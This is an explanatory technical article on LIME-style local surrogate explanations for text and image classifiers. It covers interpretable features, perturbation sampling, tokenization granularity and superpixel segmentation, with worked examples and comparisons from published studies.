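# Interpretable features and feature selection in local surrogate explanations of text and image classifiers

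## What is a local surrogate explanation, and how is one made?

A local surrogate explanation explains a single prediction by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as texts or images into classes. To make one, an analyst switches off parts of the input (a few words of a text, a few patches of an image), records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate is "local" because it only has to approximate the classifier around that one input. Its coefficients serve as the explanation by showing, for example, which words raised or lowered the probability of spam.

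The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that it uses nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so it works the same way on a decision tree as on a deep neural network.

### Two sets of features

A classifier works on features, the numbers that represent the input. For a text, these may be word embeddings, long lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar uses get similar lists. For an image, they form a tensor, a block of numbers with three colour values for every pixel. An explanation in terms of these features could be accurate but useless, because knowing that the 212th coordinate of an embedding was high doesn't help a reader. An explanation in terms of single pixels is hardly more useful. In the part on images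 in Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, Verena Haunschmid notes that many pixels contribute to a class, so changing a few at random would barely affect the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give the explanation its own features. An interpretable feature is a unit that a person can recognise, either a word or a superpixel (a connected group of similar pixels treated as one region). They write x for the input as the classifier receives it and x′ for its description in interpretable features. The vector x′ has one entry per word or superpixel, which is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is removed. For the original input, every entry is 1. The interpretable representation consists of this vector and the rule for turning such a vector back into a text or an image.

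This separation limits what an explanation can express, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no pattern of present and absent superpixels can express that, because the tone belongs to all of them. An example from Molnar suggests a similar limit for text. A spam filter classifies the comment "PSY is a good guy" as legitimate, and LIME gives the words it lists a weight of zero because removing words doesn't change the classification. If the comment passes because it lacks words typical of spam, a method that can only remove words cannot show this.

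### The procedure

The algorithm in the 2016 paper has six inputs: the classifier f, the input x, its vector x′, a number of samples N, a locality kernel πₓ that measures closeness to x, and a maximum length K for the explanation. It runs like this:

1. Draw a perturbed sample z′, a copy of x′ in which some of the 1s have become 0s.
2. Turn z′ back into a real input z, by deleting the words or greying out the superpixels whose entry is 0.
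3. Give z to the classifier and record f(z), its probability for the class in question.
4. Compute the kernel weight πₓ(z), which is larger the closer z lies to x.
5. After N rounds, fit the surrogate g with the vectors z′ as inputs and the recorded f(z) as targets, allowing at most K features, and report their weights.

The classifier takes only z as input, and the surrogate takes only z′. When there are several classes, each has its own f and its own explanation.

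Molnar works through a case small enough to check by hand. The classifier is a deep decision tree that detects spam among YouTube comments, and the comment is "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which has seven units. Five perturbed samples look like this:

| Text that remains (z) | Vector (z′) | f(z) | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 1011001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0111101 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
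| For visit my channel! ;) | 1001111 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 1011111 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0111001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The vector has one digit for each unit, in the order of the comment. The kernel weight is simply the share of units that remain, which in the second row is five out of seven. The output is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is absent, and nothing else matters. With K = 1 the surrogate is g(z′) = 0.17 + 0.82 × (1 if "channel!" is present), which reproduces all five rows exactly. (Molnar's own output lists a weight of 6.18 for the word. That is too large for a difference between two probabilities, so his fit must have used some other scale.)

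Removing several words at once can reveal effects that the simpler approach of removing them one by one misses. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one value at a time would rate both as irrelevant. The same thing happens when a spam filter flags any comment containing "free" or "prize" and a comment contains both. The filter's result changes only in a sample that lacks both words.

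There are also different ways to choose how many units to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of units to keep, uniformly at random, and then draw which ones. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe the default algorithm as independently removing or keeping each unit. In an image with 50 superpixels, the first rule produces lightly and heavily damaged copies about equally often. If the second rule removes or keeps each superpixel with equal probability, almost every copy is missing between 15 and 35 of them, and hardly any copy resembles the original.

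Each sample requires one call to the classifier, and these calls take up most of the running time. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with N = 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### The objective

In symbols, the explanation of x is the surrogate

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

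G is the family of permitted surrogates, such as linear models or decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" picks the g that minimizes their sum. This is a trade-off, because a longer explanation can follow the classifier more closely but eventually becomes too long to read.

For the loss L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error,

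L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

with the sum running over all perturbed samples. For each sample one takes the gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, squares it, and multiplies by the kernel weight. A large error on a nearly intact copy costs a lot, and the same error on a copy with most of its words missing costs little.

The kernel is exponential:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

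D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A small σ gives weight only to near-copies of x, and a very large one weights all samples almost equally. The 2016 paper suggests cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors) for text and Euclidean distance for images. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, defines the kernel on the 0/1 vectors x′ and z′ instead of on x and z. The squared Euclidean distance is then the number of units removed. With σ² = 10, a sample that lacks one word has a kernel weight of 0.90, one that lacks ten has 0.37, and one that lacks thirty has 0.05. Cosine distance on 0/1 vectors also depends only on the number of units removed. Deleting "the" from a film review therefore produces the same distance as deleting "hate", even though deleting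 "hate" changes the meaning far more.

The surrogate is a linear model, g(z′) = w_g · z′. Each interpretable feature has a weight, and the output is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. Linear regression fits the model by choosing the weights that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. In practice the model also has an intercept, a constant that it adds whichever features are present (0.17 in the spam example). The documentation of lime, the software library that accompanies the method, lists the intercept among the results.

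That leaves Ω, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to

Ω(g) = ∞ · 1[‖w_g‖₀ > K].

The symbol ‖w_g‖₀ counts the weights that are not zero, and the bracket equals 1 when that count exceeds K and 0 otherwise. The penalty is therefore infinite for any surrogate with more than K features and zero for the rest. This replaces the trade-off in the general formula with a hard limit that the user sets in advance. As Molnar points out, LIME in practice optimises only the loss. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and a text of 100 words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use an approximation they call K-LASSO, which first selects K features and then fits their weights.

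### Reading the result, and judging it

Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (April 2016) shows how to read the weights. A random forest gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 for the class "atheism", and the explanation assigns weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to the words "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the message header. If both words are removed, the probability should drop to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Anyone can test this prediction by deleting the words and running the classifier again.

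Whether such predictions hold in general depends on the explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the classifier does. One measure of faithfulness is local fidelity, the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the classifier's on the perturbed samples, which is usually reported as R². R² is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's total squared error to the total squared error of a constant guess at the average output. It is 1 when the surrogate matches the classifier exactly on these samples and 0 when the surrogate does no better than the constant guess. The lime library returns R² with every explanation.

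A linear surrogate gets an imperfect score on the filter that fires on "free" or "prize". The filter outputs 1 for three of the four combinations of the two words and 0 for the fourth. If the combinations are equally likely and equally weighted, the best linear surrogate has an intercept of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each word. It outputs 1.25 when both words are present, which is too high to be a probability, and misses the filter's output by 0.25 in all four cases. Its R² is two thirds. More samples would not help, because a sum of separate contributions from each word cannot reproduce an "or" rule. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They propose estimating the fit on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user.

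A surrogate can also have a high R² and still explain little. ELI5's developers, whose software library also includes a version of LIME, caution that this can happen when the perturbed samples are too easy and uniform, or when the kernel gives nearly all of them so little weight that the region it covers is too small to be interesting.

Stability is a separate property: how little the explanation changes when someone computes it again, uses a nearly identical input, or changes the settings. In the "free or prize" case with K = 1, each word alone gives a surrogate with a weight of 0.5 and an R² of one third. Random sampling therefore decides which word the explanation names, and two runs can disagree while fitting the filter equally well. Sokol and colleagues observe that only a fixed random seed, which makes the computer draw the same samples every time, guarantees a reproducible explanation.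 Fixing the seed doesn't improve the fit, however, so a bad surrogate will come out the same on every run.

### Where the idea came from, and what became of it

Researchers were training simple models on the outputs of complicated ones before LIME. Sokol and colleagues trace surrogate explanations to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1996 extracted decision trees from trained neural networks, using each tree to approximate a whole network. Interest in explaining single decisions came later, and the 2016 LIME paper cites two works on it.

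The first is by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the input, which gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which the probability would change if that feature increased slightly. For classifiers that output only a label, they first build an imitation that estimates probabilities from the labels the classifier gives to nearby data points, and then take the imitation's gradient. Their test on flower measurements (tabular data, not text or images) shows why a local explanation can be useful. The classifier separates one species of iris from two others, one with smaller petals and one with larger petals, so a single global statement about petal size would have been wrong for half the cases. Ribeiro and colleagues object that gradients are close to zero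 where the classifier is most confident, and that the imitation has to approximate the classifier everywhere.

The second work, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, does perturb inputs. They consider every subset of the feature values and divide the prediction among the values using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Since the number of subsets grows exponentially, they estimate the shares by sampling. In "1 OR 1" each value receives 1/8. The shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual result, 1, and the 3/4 expected when neither value is known. Compared with this earlier work, LIME mainly made explanations easier for people to read, by using features they can recognise and limiting how many appear.

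Later authors tend to treat LIME as one combination of replaceable parts. Sokol and colleagues separate three choices: the interpretable representation, the method of sampling data around the input, and the surrogate with its fitting procedure. For example, a decision tree could replace the linear model and would give logical conditions instead of weights. But the choices constrain each other. For text and images, the sampling has to be done on the 0/1 vector, since random changes to raw characters or pixels would be meaningless. Each vector should also translate back into exactly one input. Words and superpixels meet this condition once the replacement for a removed unit is fixed, but binned numbers in a table don't, because translating them back introduces randomness.

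Researchers have replaced each of these parts many times. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025, and their main table lists 48 variants. By their labels, 32 of the 48 aim at better fidelity, better stability or both, which suggests where users have had trouble. Surprisingly few variants are specific to images or text, the data that first made LIME attractive. Six handle only images and two only text, compared with 21 for tabular data. It is hard to tell which variants are improvements, because Knab and colleagues found code missing for half of the techniques, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

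## How is a text turned into words that can be switched on and off?

A classifier might take the one-line film review "not good, but the acting is good" and output the probability that it is positive. The classifier accepts only strings, so every 0/1 vector has to be converted back into a string.

The lime library splits a text wherever it finds something other than a letter, a digit or an underscore. Here that gives seven words, six of them different. By default the library makes one interpretable feature for each different word, so the vector has six entries (not, good, but, the, acting, is) and the review itself is 111111. Two perturbed samples look like this:

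| Words switched off | Vector | String that goes to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| but, the | 110011 | "not good, acting is good" |
| good | 101111 | "not , but the acting is" |

In the second row, both occurrences of "good" disappear together. The library keeps the remaining words in order and leaves the spaces and the comma in place, so the real strings also contain some doubled spaces. The LIME source code draws the number of words to remove uniformly, as the 2016 paper does, and can remove all of them. With six features, about one sample in six therefore contains no words. The classifier then receives only a comma and some spaces, and its output for that string is used in the regression like any other.

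The vector has meaning only for this review, because its second entry stands for "good" here and for some other word in the next text. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call such representations implicitly local.

### Distinct words, positions and characters

The LIME documentation lists two settings that change what counts as a feature. The first, `bow`, is short for "bag of words", a text treated as a collection of words without order. It is on by default and produces the six features above. With `bow` off, every position in the text becomes its own feature, and the library replaces each removed word with the placeholder UNKWORDZ. The second setting, `char_level`, makes single characters the features and, according to the documentation, should be used with `bow` off.

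| Features | Number in the review | Can the first "good" go alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words (default) | 6 | No |
| Word positions | 7 | Yes: "not UNKWORDZ, but the acting is good" |
| Character positions | 32, with spaces and comma | Only as four separate letters |

The first two options can give quite different explanations. Suppose a classifier has learned that praise in an opening clause is usually taken back later. A "good" before the comma lowers the probability of a positive review by 0.3, a "good" after the comma raises it by 0.3, and no other word has any effect. The review gets 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.5. With one feature per distinct word, the two occurrences are always removed together and their effects cancel, so every perturbed sample also gets 0.5. All the weights are therefore zero, as if the classifier ignored the text. With one feature per position, the first "good" gets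 a weight of −0.3 and the second +0.3, matching their actual effects on the classifier's output.

Position features are not always better, though. Suppose another classifier outputs 0.8 if "good" occurs anywhere and 0.3 if it doesn't. A single feature for the distinct word "good" gets a weight of 0.5 and fits perfectly. With two position features, either occurrence is enough to produce the higher output, as with "free" and "prize" in the spam filter. On the same assumptions, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.25, and R² is again two thirds.

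The library's documentation recommends distinguishing words by position only when the classifier uses word order. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current text classifiers, do use it, so the default setting doesn't suit them according to the documentation. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around the same library, turns `bow` off by default. An analyst who uses the library directly and one who uses DIANNA can therefore get different explanations of the same prediction, even if both keep the default settings.

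The splitting rule cuts "don't" into "don" and "t", and it treats "Good" and "good" as two features even if the classifier ignores capitals. An exclamation mark or a smiley is never a feature, so it stays in every perturbed sample, and any effect it has by itself becomes part of the intercept. Chinese is written without spaces, so all the text between two punctuation marks becomes one "word". Users can supply their own splitting function to avoid these problems. Knab and colleagues mention lowercasing and removing stop words (very common words such as "the") as possible preparation for LIME. Removing stop words is risky for reviews, because many lists of them include "not".

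### Phrases

Single words are poor features when a classifier responds to combinations of words. Suppose the classifier starts at 0.5 and adds 0.2 for each "good", but subtracts 0.2 instead if the "good" directly follows "not". The review again gets 0.5. With one feature per position, and all combinations equally likely and equally weighted, the best linear surrogate gives "not" a weight of −0.2, the first "good" 0 and the second "good" +0.2, with an R² of two thirds. The zero is misleading, because masking the first "good" in this review would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The surrogate averages over samples with and without "not", and the first "good" has opposite effects in these two groups.

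If "not good" is a single unit, it gets −0.2, the second "good" gets +0.2, and the fit is perfect. The larger unit captures an interaction that separate words could not, but it no longer shows what each of its two words does. The lime library allows such units because a custom splitting function can return "not good" as one token.

Sokol and Flach recommend n-grams (sequences of n neighbouring words) for capturing such dependencies, and note that a unit may also combine words that are not adjacent. But n-grams can overlap. "Not good" and "good, but" share the word "good", so switching one off completely also changes the other. The analyst therefore has to divide the text into phrases that don't overlap, and if that division separates "not" from "good", the units no longer capture the dependency between them.

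### Sub-word tokens

A transformer's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. These tokens can be used as the interpretable features. For example, ferret, a library for explaining transformers, writes the text as a string of token numbers and has LIME treat each number as a word. The features then match the classifier's input exactly, but a reader may have to interpret a weight for part of a word.

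Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present *Interpreto*, a library that runs LIME on tokens, words or sentences. They made words the default because sub-word tokens are hard to interpret. In their comparison, none of four other libraries (Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP) offers this choice of units.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, also uses whole words as the main unit and tokens only for a secondary comparison. The paper audits transformers that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers in a single pass. In one task, the models sort emergency patients by urgency, and the tokenizer can break a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" into fragments that mean nothing to a doctor. The lime library's default split would also break the reading, at the slash.

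Another approach is to compute weights for the tokens and combine them into words afterwards. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for SHAP, a relative of LIME that estimates Shapley values. The paper adds up the values of all tokens in a word, with extra rules for repairing wrongly merged words such as "tuesdayquoting". Adding is also natural for a linear surrogate, since the sum is its estimate of the effect of removing the whole word. But those weights come partly from texts that contain only fragments of the word, and the classifier may respond oddly to fragments.

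*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, on word-based tasks, perturbation methods were much more reliable when they altered stretches of sound aligned with words than when they scored finer slices and aggregated the scores. This is only suggestive for text, but the same argument favours perturbing whole words over aggregating scores for word fragments.

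### Sentences, and the number of weights to estimate

Smaller units show more precisely which parts of a text matter, but there are more of them, and each needs a weight. The 512 samples in Delaunay's audit are enough to try every on/off pattern of nine units, but ten units have 1,024 patterns, and each further unit doubles the number.

A regression doesn't need every pattern, but it does need enough samples to separate the effect of each unit from chance. Suppose each unit is missing from half of the samples, independently of the others. In plain least squares, the standard error of a weight (the typical size of its chance error) is then roughly

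2s / √(N − d),

where s is the typical size of the surrogate's error on a sample, N the number of samples and d the number of units. Take a text of 138 words in five sentences, with s = 0.1 and N = 512. The standard error is about 0.009 for a sentence and 0.010 for a word, which is hardly any difference. The effects are what differ. If one sentence is worth 0.3 and its 27 words share this evenly, each word is worth only 0.011, about the same as its chance error. With 5,000 samples, the library's default, the error for a word falls to 0.003. An even split is the hard case, of course. When one word carries most of the effect, far fewer samples will find it.

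Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, tested sentences against words on passages of about this length (137.7 words and 5.1 sentences on average). Their method, GUTEK, switches off whole sentences, starting with the samples that lose the fewest, and fits an unweighted linear regression. The test used classifiers that decide whether a passage answers a question, so the correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer. For LIME they added up the word weights in each sentence. The score measures the overlap between the chosen and the correct sentences, with 100 as the maximum:

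| Method | Samples | Overlap, first classifier | Overlap, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK (sentences) | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| LIME (words) | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME (words) | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours sentences. The right answer is always a sentence, GUTEK also draws its samples differently, and ten samples cannot determine the weights of a hundred or so words. The lack of samples probably does not fully explain the gap, since Rychener and colleagues report that GUTEK still scored higher than LIME with 1,000 samples on a random subset of the passages.

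They suspect that part of the remaining gap arises because removing random words breaks a text's grammar, and a classifier trained on normal prose may respond unpredictably to the result. They compared embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the language model BERT with embeddings of altered copies. The distance between the two sets was 4.1 after removing a random sentence and 8.6 after removing the same number of random words.

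More recent work on long or generated texts also moves towards larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) switches LIME to sentences on the grounds that removing tokens corrupts the syntax. (It describes standard LIME as working on sub-word tokens, which is not the lime library's default.) In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) complain that existing methods pick out scattered tokens or give many tokens a low value each. They train a separate neural network to highlight segments instead. This is not a surrogate method, but their complaint applies to LIME on a long document.

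Larger units lose precision. In a negative film review that Rychener and colleagues explain by word and by sentence, LIME highlights "worst". The sentence-level explanation shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay, but the reader has to guess which word in the sentence mattered. Finding the important sentences first and then the important words inside them would keep the number of weights small, although the second step still produces broken sentences. Rychener and colleagues suggest words for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long documents whose sentences depend strongly on each other. That seems sensible, and an analyst who is unsure can run the explanation at two levels and check whether the highlighted words lie in the highlighted sentences.

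### Word order and absent words

Perturbed samples never change the order of the words. The review has the same six distinct words as "good, but the acting is not good", which gives the opposite opinion of the acting. Under the default setting, both reviews therefore have the same six features and the vector 111111. Their explanations may differ because the classifier receives different strings, but neither can attribute any effect to word order. Position features distinguish the two occurrences of "good" and can show that "not" matters where it stands, but they cannot show whether it would matter elsewhere, because no sample moves it. A phrase unit such as "not good" captures the joint effect of neighbouring words but does not test another order either.

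Explanations also cannot include words that are absent from the text, as with the comment "PSY is a good guy". The documentation describes this limit, and Sokol and Flach observe that an altered text never has more tokens than the original. Adding absent words as features would require a feature for every word in the vocabulary and a rule for where to insert each one. Removing a word also does not show what a different word would have done in its place. The weight of "good" reflects the difference between a review that contains "good" and one that has a gap or a placeholder there, so a reader who wants to know how the classifier would have treated "decent" has to substitute it and run the classifier again.

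## How is an image divided into regions, and how much does the division matter?

Before LIME can switch off parts of an image, it needs a rule for grouping the pixels into regions, because a photograph has no built-in divisions like the spaces between words. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 400 pixels wide and 300 high, the rule sorts 120,000 pixels. It determines whether LIME can remove the dog as a whole, leg by leg, or only together with some of the lawn. It also determines how many weights the regression has to estimate.

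### Four segmentation algorithms

By default, the lime library divides images with quickshift, which Garreau (2022) analyses mathematically in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. It first computes a density for every pixel, which is high when many nearby pixels have similar colours. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts any link longer than a maximum distance. Pixels that remain linked, directly or through others, form a region, so each region has exactly one density peak.

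Quickshift's kernel size, maximum distance and ratio control how it divides an image. The kernel size is the scale on which quickshift measures density, and quickshift looks for a denser pixel up to three times that far in each direction. According to the pydocs documentation page *quickshift*, a higher kernel size or maximum distance gives fewer regions, and a higher ratio gives colour more weight relative to position. The lime source code sets the kernel size to 4, the maximum distance to 200 and the ratio to 0.2.

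None of these settings is a number of regions, but Garreau shows how to estimate one for areas of uniform colour. There, densities differ only through random noise, so every pixel in a search window has the same chance of being the peak. With lime's kernel size the window measures 25 by 25 pixels, which gives about one region for every 625 pixels. If the sky fills the upper half of the dog picture, quickshift cuts it into roughly 96 regions that all look the same, and each of them gets its own weight. (The derivation uses a slightly simplified version of the algorithm and assumes that the noise in different pixels is independent.)

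The number of regions also depends on the image's resolution. In Garreau's tests on three collections of photographs, with no limit on link length, halving an image's height and width divided the number of regions by about four. Doubling the kernel size had nearly the same effect. One photograph had 20 regions at half size, 87 at full size, and 19 at full size with the kernel size doubled. Lime's maximum distance is too large to cut many links, so the same rule should hold there. A user who explains the same photograph at twice the height and width, and changes nothing else, should get about four times as many features.

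Quickshift does better at sharp edges. Density rises with distance from the edge on both sides, so the links lead away from it and regions rarely cross it. Garreau proves this for colour differences of at least three times the kernel size. With lime's settings, that would be about 60 on a lightness scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. The proof doesn't cover weaker edges, such as the one between a brown dog and dry grass.

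Quickshift uses a little random noise to break ties between pixels of equal density. According to the LIME documentation, the library draws a new random seed for the segmentation unless the user fixes one. Two runs can therefore divide an area of perfectly uniform colour, such as the background of a computer drawing, into different regions before LIME draws any samples.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) lets the user ask for a number of regions. It places that many centres on a regular grid, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance it uses:

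D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² ).

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, S is the grid spacing, and m sets how compact the regions are. Asking for 48 regions in the dog picture gives S = 50. A centre 25 pixels away then counts as much as a colour difference of 5 when m = 10, or 20 when m = 40. Regions are closer to squares when m is high, and can follow the dog's outline when it is low.

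Felzenszwalb's method starts with every pixel as its own region and merges neighbouring regions when the colour difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. Raising the scale setting makes merging easier, which gives fewer and larger regions, but the user cannot choose the number of regions directly. Schallner and colleagues note that the regions are usually very irregular in size and shape. For example, the whole sky may become one region while a dog's collar is split into several.

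Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape in which strong changes of brightness are ridges. It floods this landscape from a set of starting points, called markers, and each region is the set of pixels that water from one marker reaches first. The number of markers therefore sets the number of regions. The method is called "compact" because it adds a penalty on distance from the marker, which keeps regions similar in size.

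Two programs can use the same algorithm and still produce very different features. The quickshift preset in visualime, a separate library that applies LIME to images, has a maximum distance of 6. At that setting, Garreau's formula gives one region per 113 pixels or so of uniform colour, or some 530 regions for the sky instead of 96. The formula is less reliable when the maximum distance is small, but its error is unlikely to account for the whole difference. For SLIC and watershed, the library's presets set a target of 250 regions.

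### Grids and segmentation models

The simplest division is a fixed grid, which does not depend on the image's content. A 7×7 grid cuts every image into exactly 49 rectangles, so all images have the same number of features, but the grid lines cut through objects.

At the other extreme, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, take their regions from a segmentation model, a neural network that has learned from a large collection of images how to outline objects. The four algorithms above know only colour and position, so they tend to split a black-and-white dog into black parts and white parts. A segmentation model can outline the whole animal. Their variant, DSEG-LIME, mainly uses Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and works as follows:

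1. SAM receives a grid of 32 by 32 points and outlines whatever it finds at them.
2. DSEG-LIME discards outlines that cover fewer than 500 pixels.
3. The remaining outlines can overlap, since SAM may outline both a car and its door. DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree, with the door below the car, and uses only the top level at first.
4. Pixels outside every outline join the nearest region, and LIME then runs as usual.

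The user can ask for a second round, which splits the regions with the highest weights into their parts and computes new weights. This is like finding the important sentences in a text and then the important words inside them. Knab and colleagues test this on an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the network EfficientNetB4 labels "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first round highlights the whole animal, and the second highlights its striped parts.

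SAM sometimes fails to divide an image. For a hermit crab that hardly stands out from the sand, it returned the whole image as one region, and an explanation with a single feature cannot show which part of the image mattered. SLIC still divided that image into regions that LIME could use as features.

### Comparisons on cells and photographs

Schallner and colleagues published one of the earlier comparisons in 2019. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognise malaria in pictures of single blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy. They then marked the visible sign of infection by hand in 100 pictures of infected cells. For the 85 that the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between this mark and the region LIME ranked first. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

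| Segmentation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, standard settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.98 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that methods other than quickshift suit LIME better, but their results equally support the conclusion that tuning matters more than the choice of method. Tuning the settings to maximise the overlap score raised quickshift's score by 0.37, three times the gap between the best and worst tuned methods. The top scores are also surprisingly high, since a region would have to match a hand-drawn mark almost pixel for pixel to reach them. The overlap measures agreement with a person about where the parasite is, and the network may have responded to something else.

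Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used the classifier itself to evaluate explanations. To find out which step of a perturbation method matters most, they recombined the parts of several methods in over 300 ways. The parts included a 7×7 grid and SLIC with 49 centres, four sampling schemes, and five ways of computing a score for each region, one of which was LIME's linear regression. They explained the top predictions of three networks on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class.

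They graded each explanation by covering the photograph in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the classifier's average output in the first pass minus its average output in the second, so a good explanation gives a large difference. The table shows this difference in percent, averaged over all sampling schemes and networks. It leaves out one of the five scoring methods, which they ran only with simpler sampling schemes.

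| Division | LIME's regression | Range of the four scoring methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | 15.0 | 14.6 to 15.8 |
| SLIC, 49 centres | 17.4 | 17.1 to 18.0 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.4 points for LIME, twice the largest difference between scoring methods on the same division. Since both divisions have about 49 regions, the gain must come from the shapes of the regions.

Smoothing the regions' scores can reduce the grid's disadvantage. Pihlgren and Främling made each region's mask fade out towards its edges, so a pixel near a border was partly hidden whenever any of the adjoining regions was masked. This let them give each pixel a weighted average of the surrounding regions' scores. With this smoothing, LIME's regression reached 16.8 on the grid and 18.2 on SLIC.

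The number of samples mattered more than the division. With random sampling, LIME's regression scored 6.8 from 50 samples, 24.1 from 400, and 25.8 from several thousand. The first score is probably so low because the regression has 50 unknowns (49 weights and an intercept), so 50 samples leave no extras to average out chance. RISE, which averages the classifier's output over the samples in which a region is visible, scored 16.0 from the same 50 samples. So the scoring method makes little difference only when there are enough samples.

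Knab and colleagues compared SAM with all four algorithms on 97 real images and three computer-generated ones. They adjusted each algorithm to produce about as many regions as SAM, which averaged 21 per image. The classifier was EfficientNetB4, LIME used 256 samples, and each explanation included up to three regions. They then counted how often the prediction changed when they removed those regions, and how often it stayed the same when they kept only those regions.

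| Division | Changed after removal | Survived on its own | Share of image named |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 17% |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% |

SAM has a large lead in the removal test but none in the other test, probably because it keeps objects whole. If a dog is one region, removing that region removes the whole dog, but if the dog is split into six, an explanation limited to three regions leaves half of it in the image, which may be enough for the classifier. The second round of DSEG-LIME supports this explanation, because after it split the top objects into parts, removal changed only 45 predictions. SAM's explanations also cover more of the image, which makes removal more damaging, but this accounts for the lead less well because SLIC's explanations cover nearly as much and removing them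 changed only 39 predictions.

SAM also did worse when Knab and colleagues removed regions one at a time in order of weight and recorded how much confidence remained after each removal. Plain LIME scored 1.12 with SAM, 0.81 with SLIC and 0.79 with watershed, where lower is better.

People clearly preferred SAM's regions. Knab and colleagues asked 87 participants to rank the five explanations for each of 20 images from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). SAM averaged 4.16, Felzenszwalb's method came second with 3.25, and quickshift, the default, came last with 1.99. But participants were judging which picture best explained the predicted concept, so they may have preferred a cleanly outlined guitar whether or not the prediction depended on the whole guitar.

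### Scanned documents

A scanned invoice consists of text, ruled lines and blank paper, with few objects in the usual sense. Superpixels cut across the text, lines and blank areas. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the scans and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking classes that the network often confuses.

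Their version of LIME gave each region a 50% chance of being hidden and painted hidden regions black. It fitted a linear model to all regions without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The lime library applies such a penalty by default, through ridge regression, so its users may see somewhat different values.

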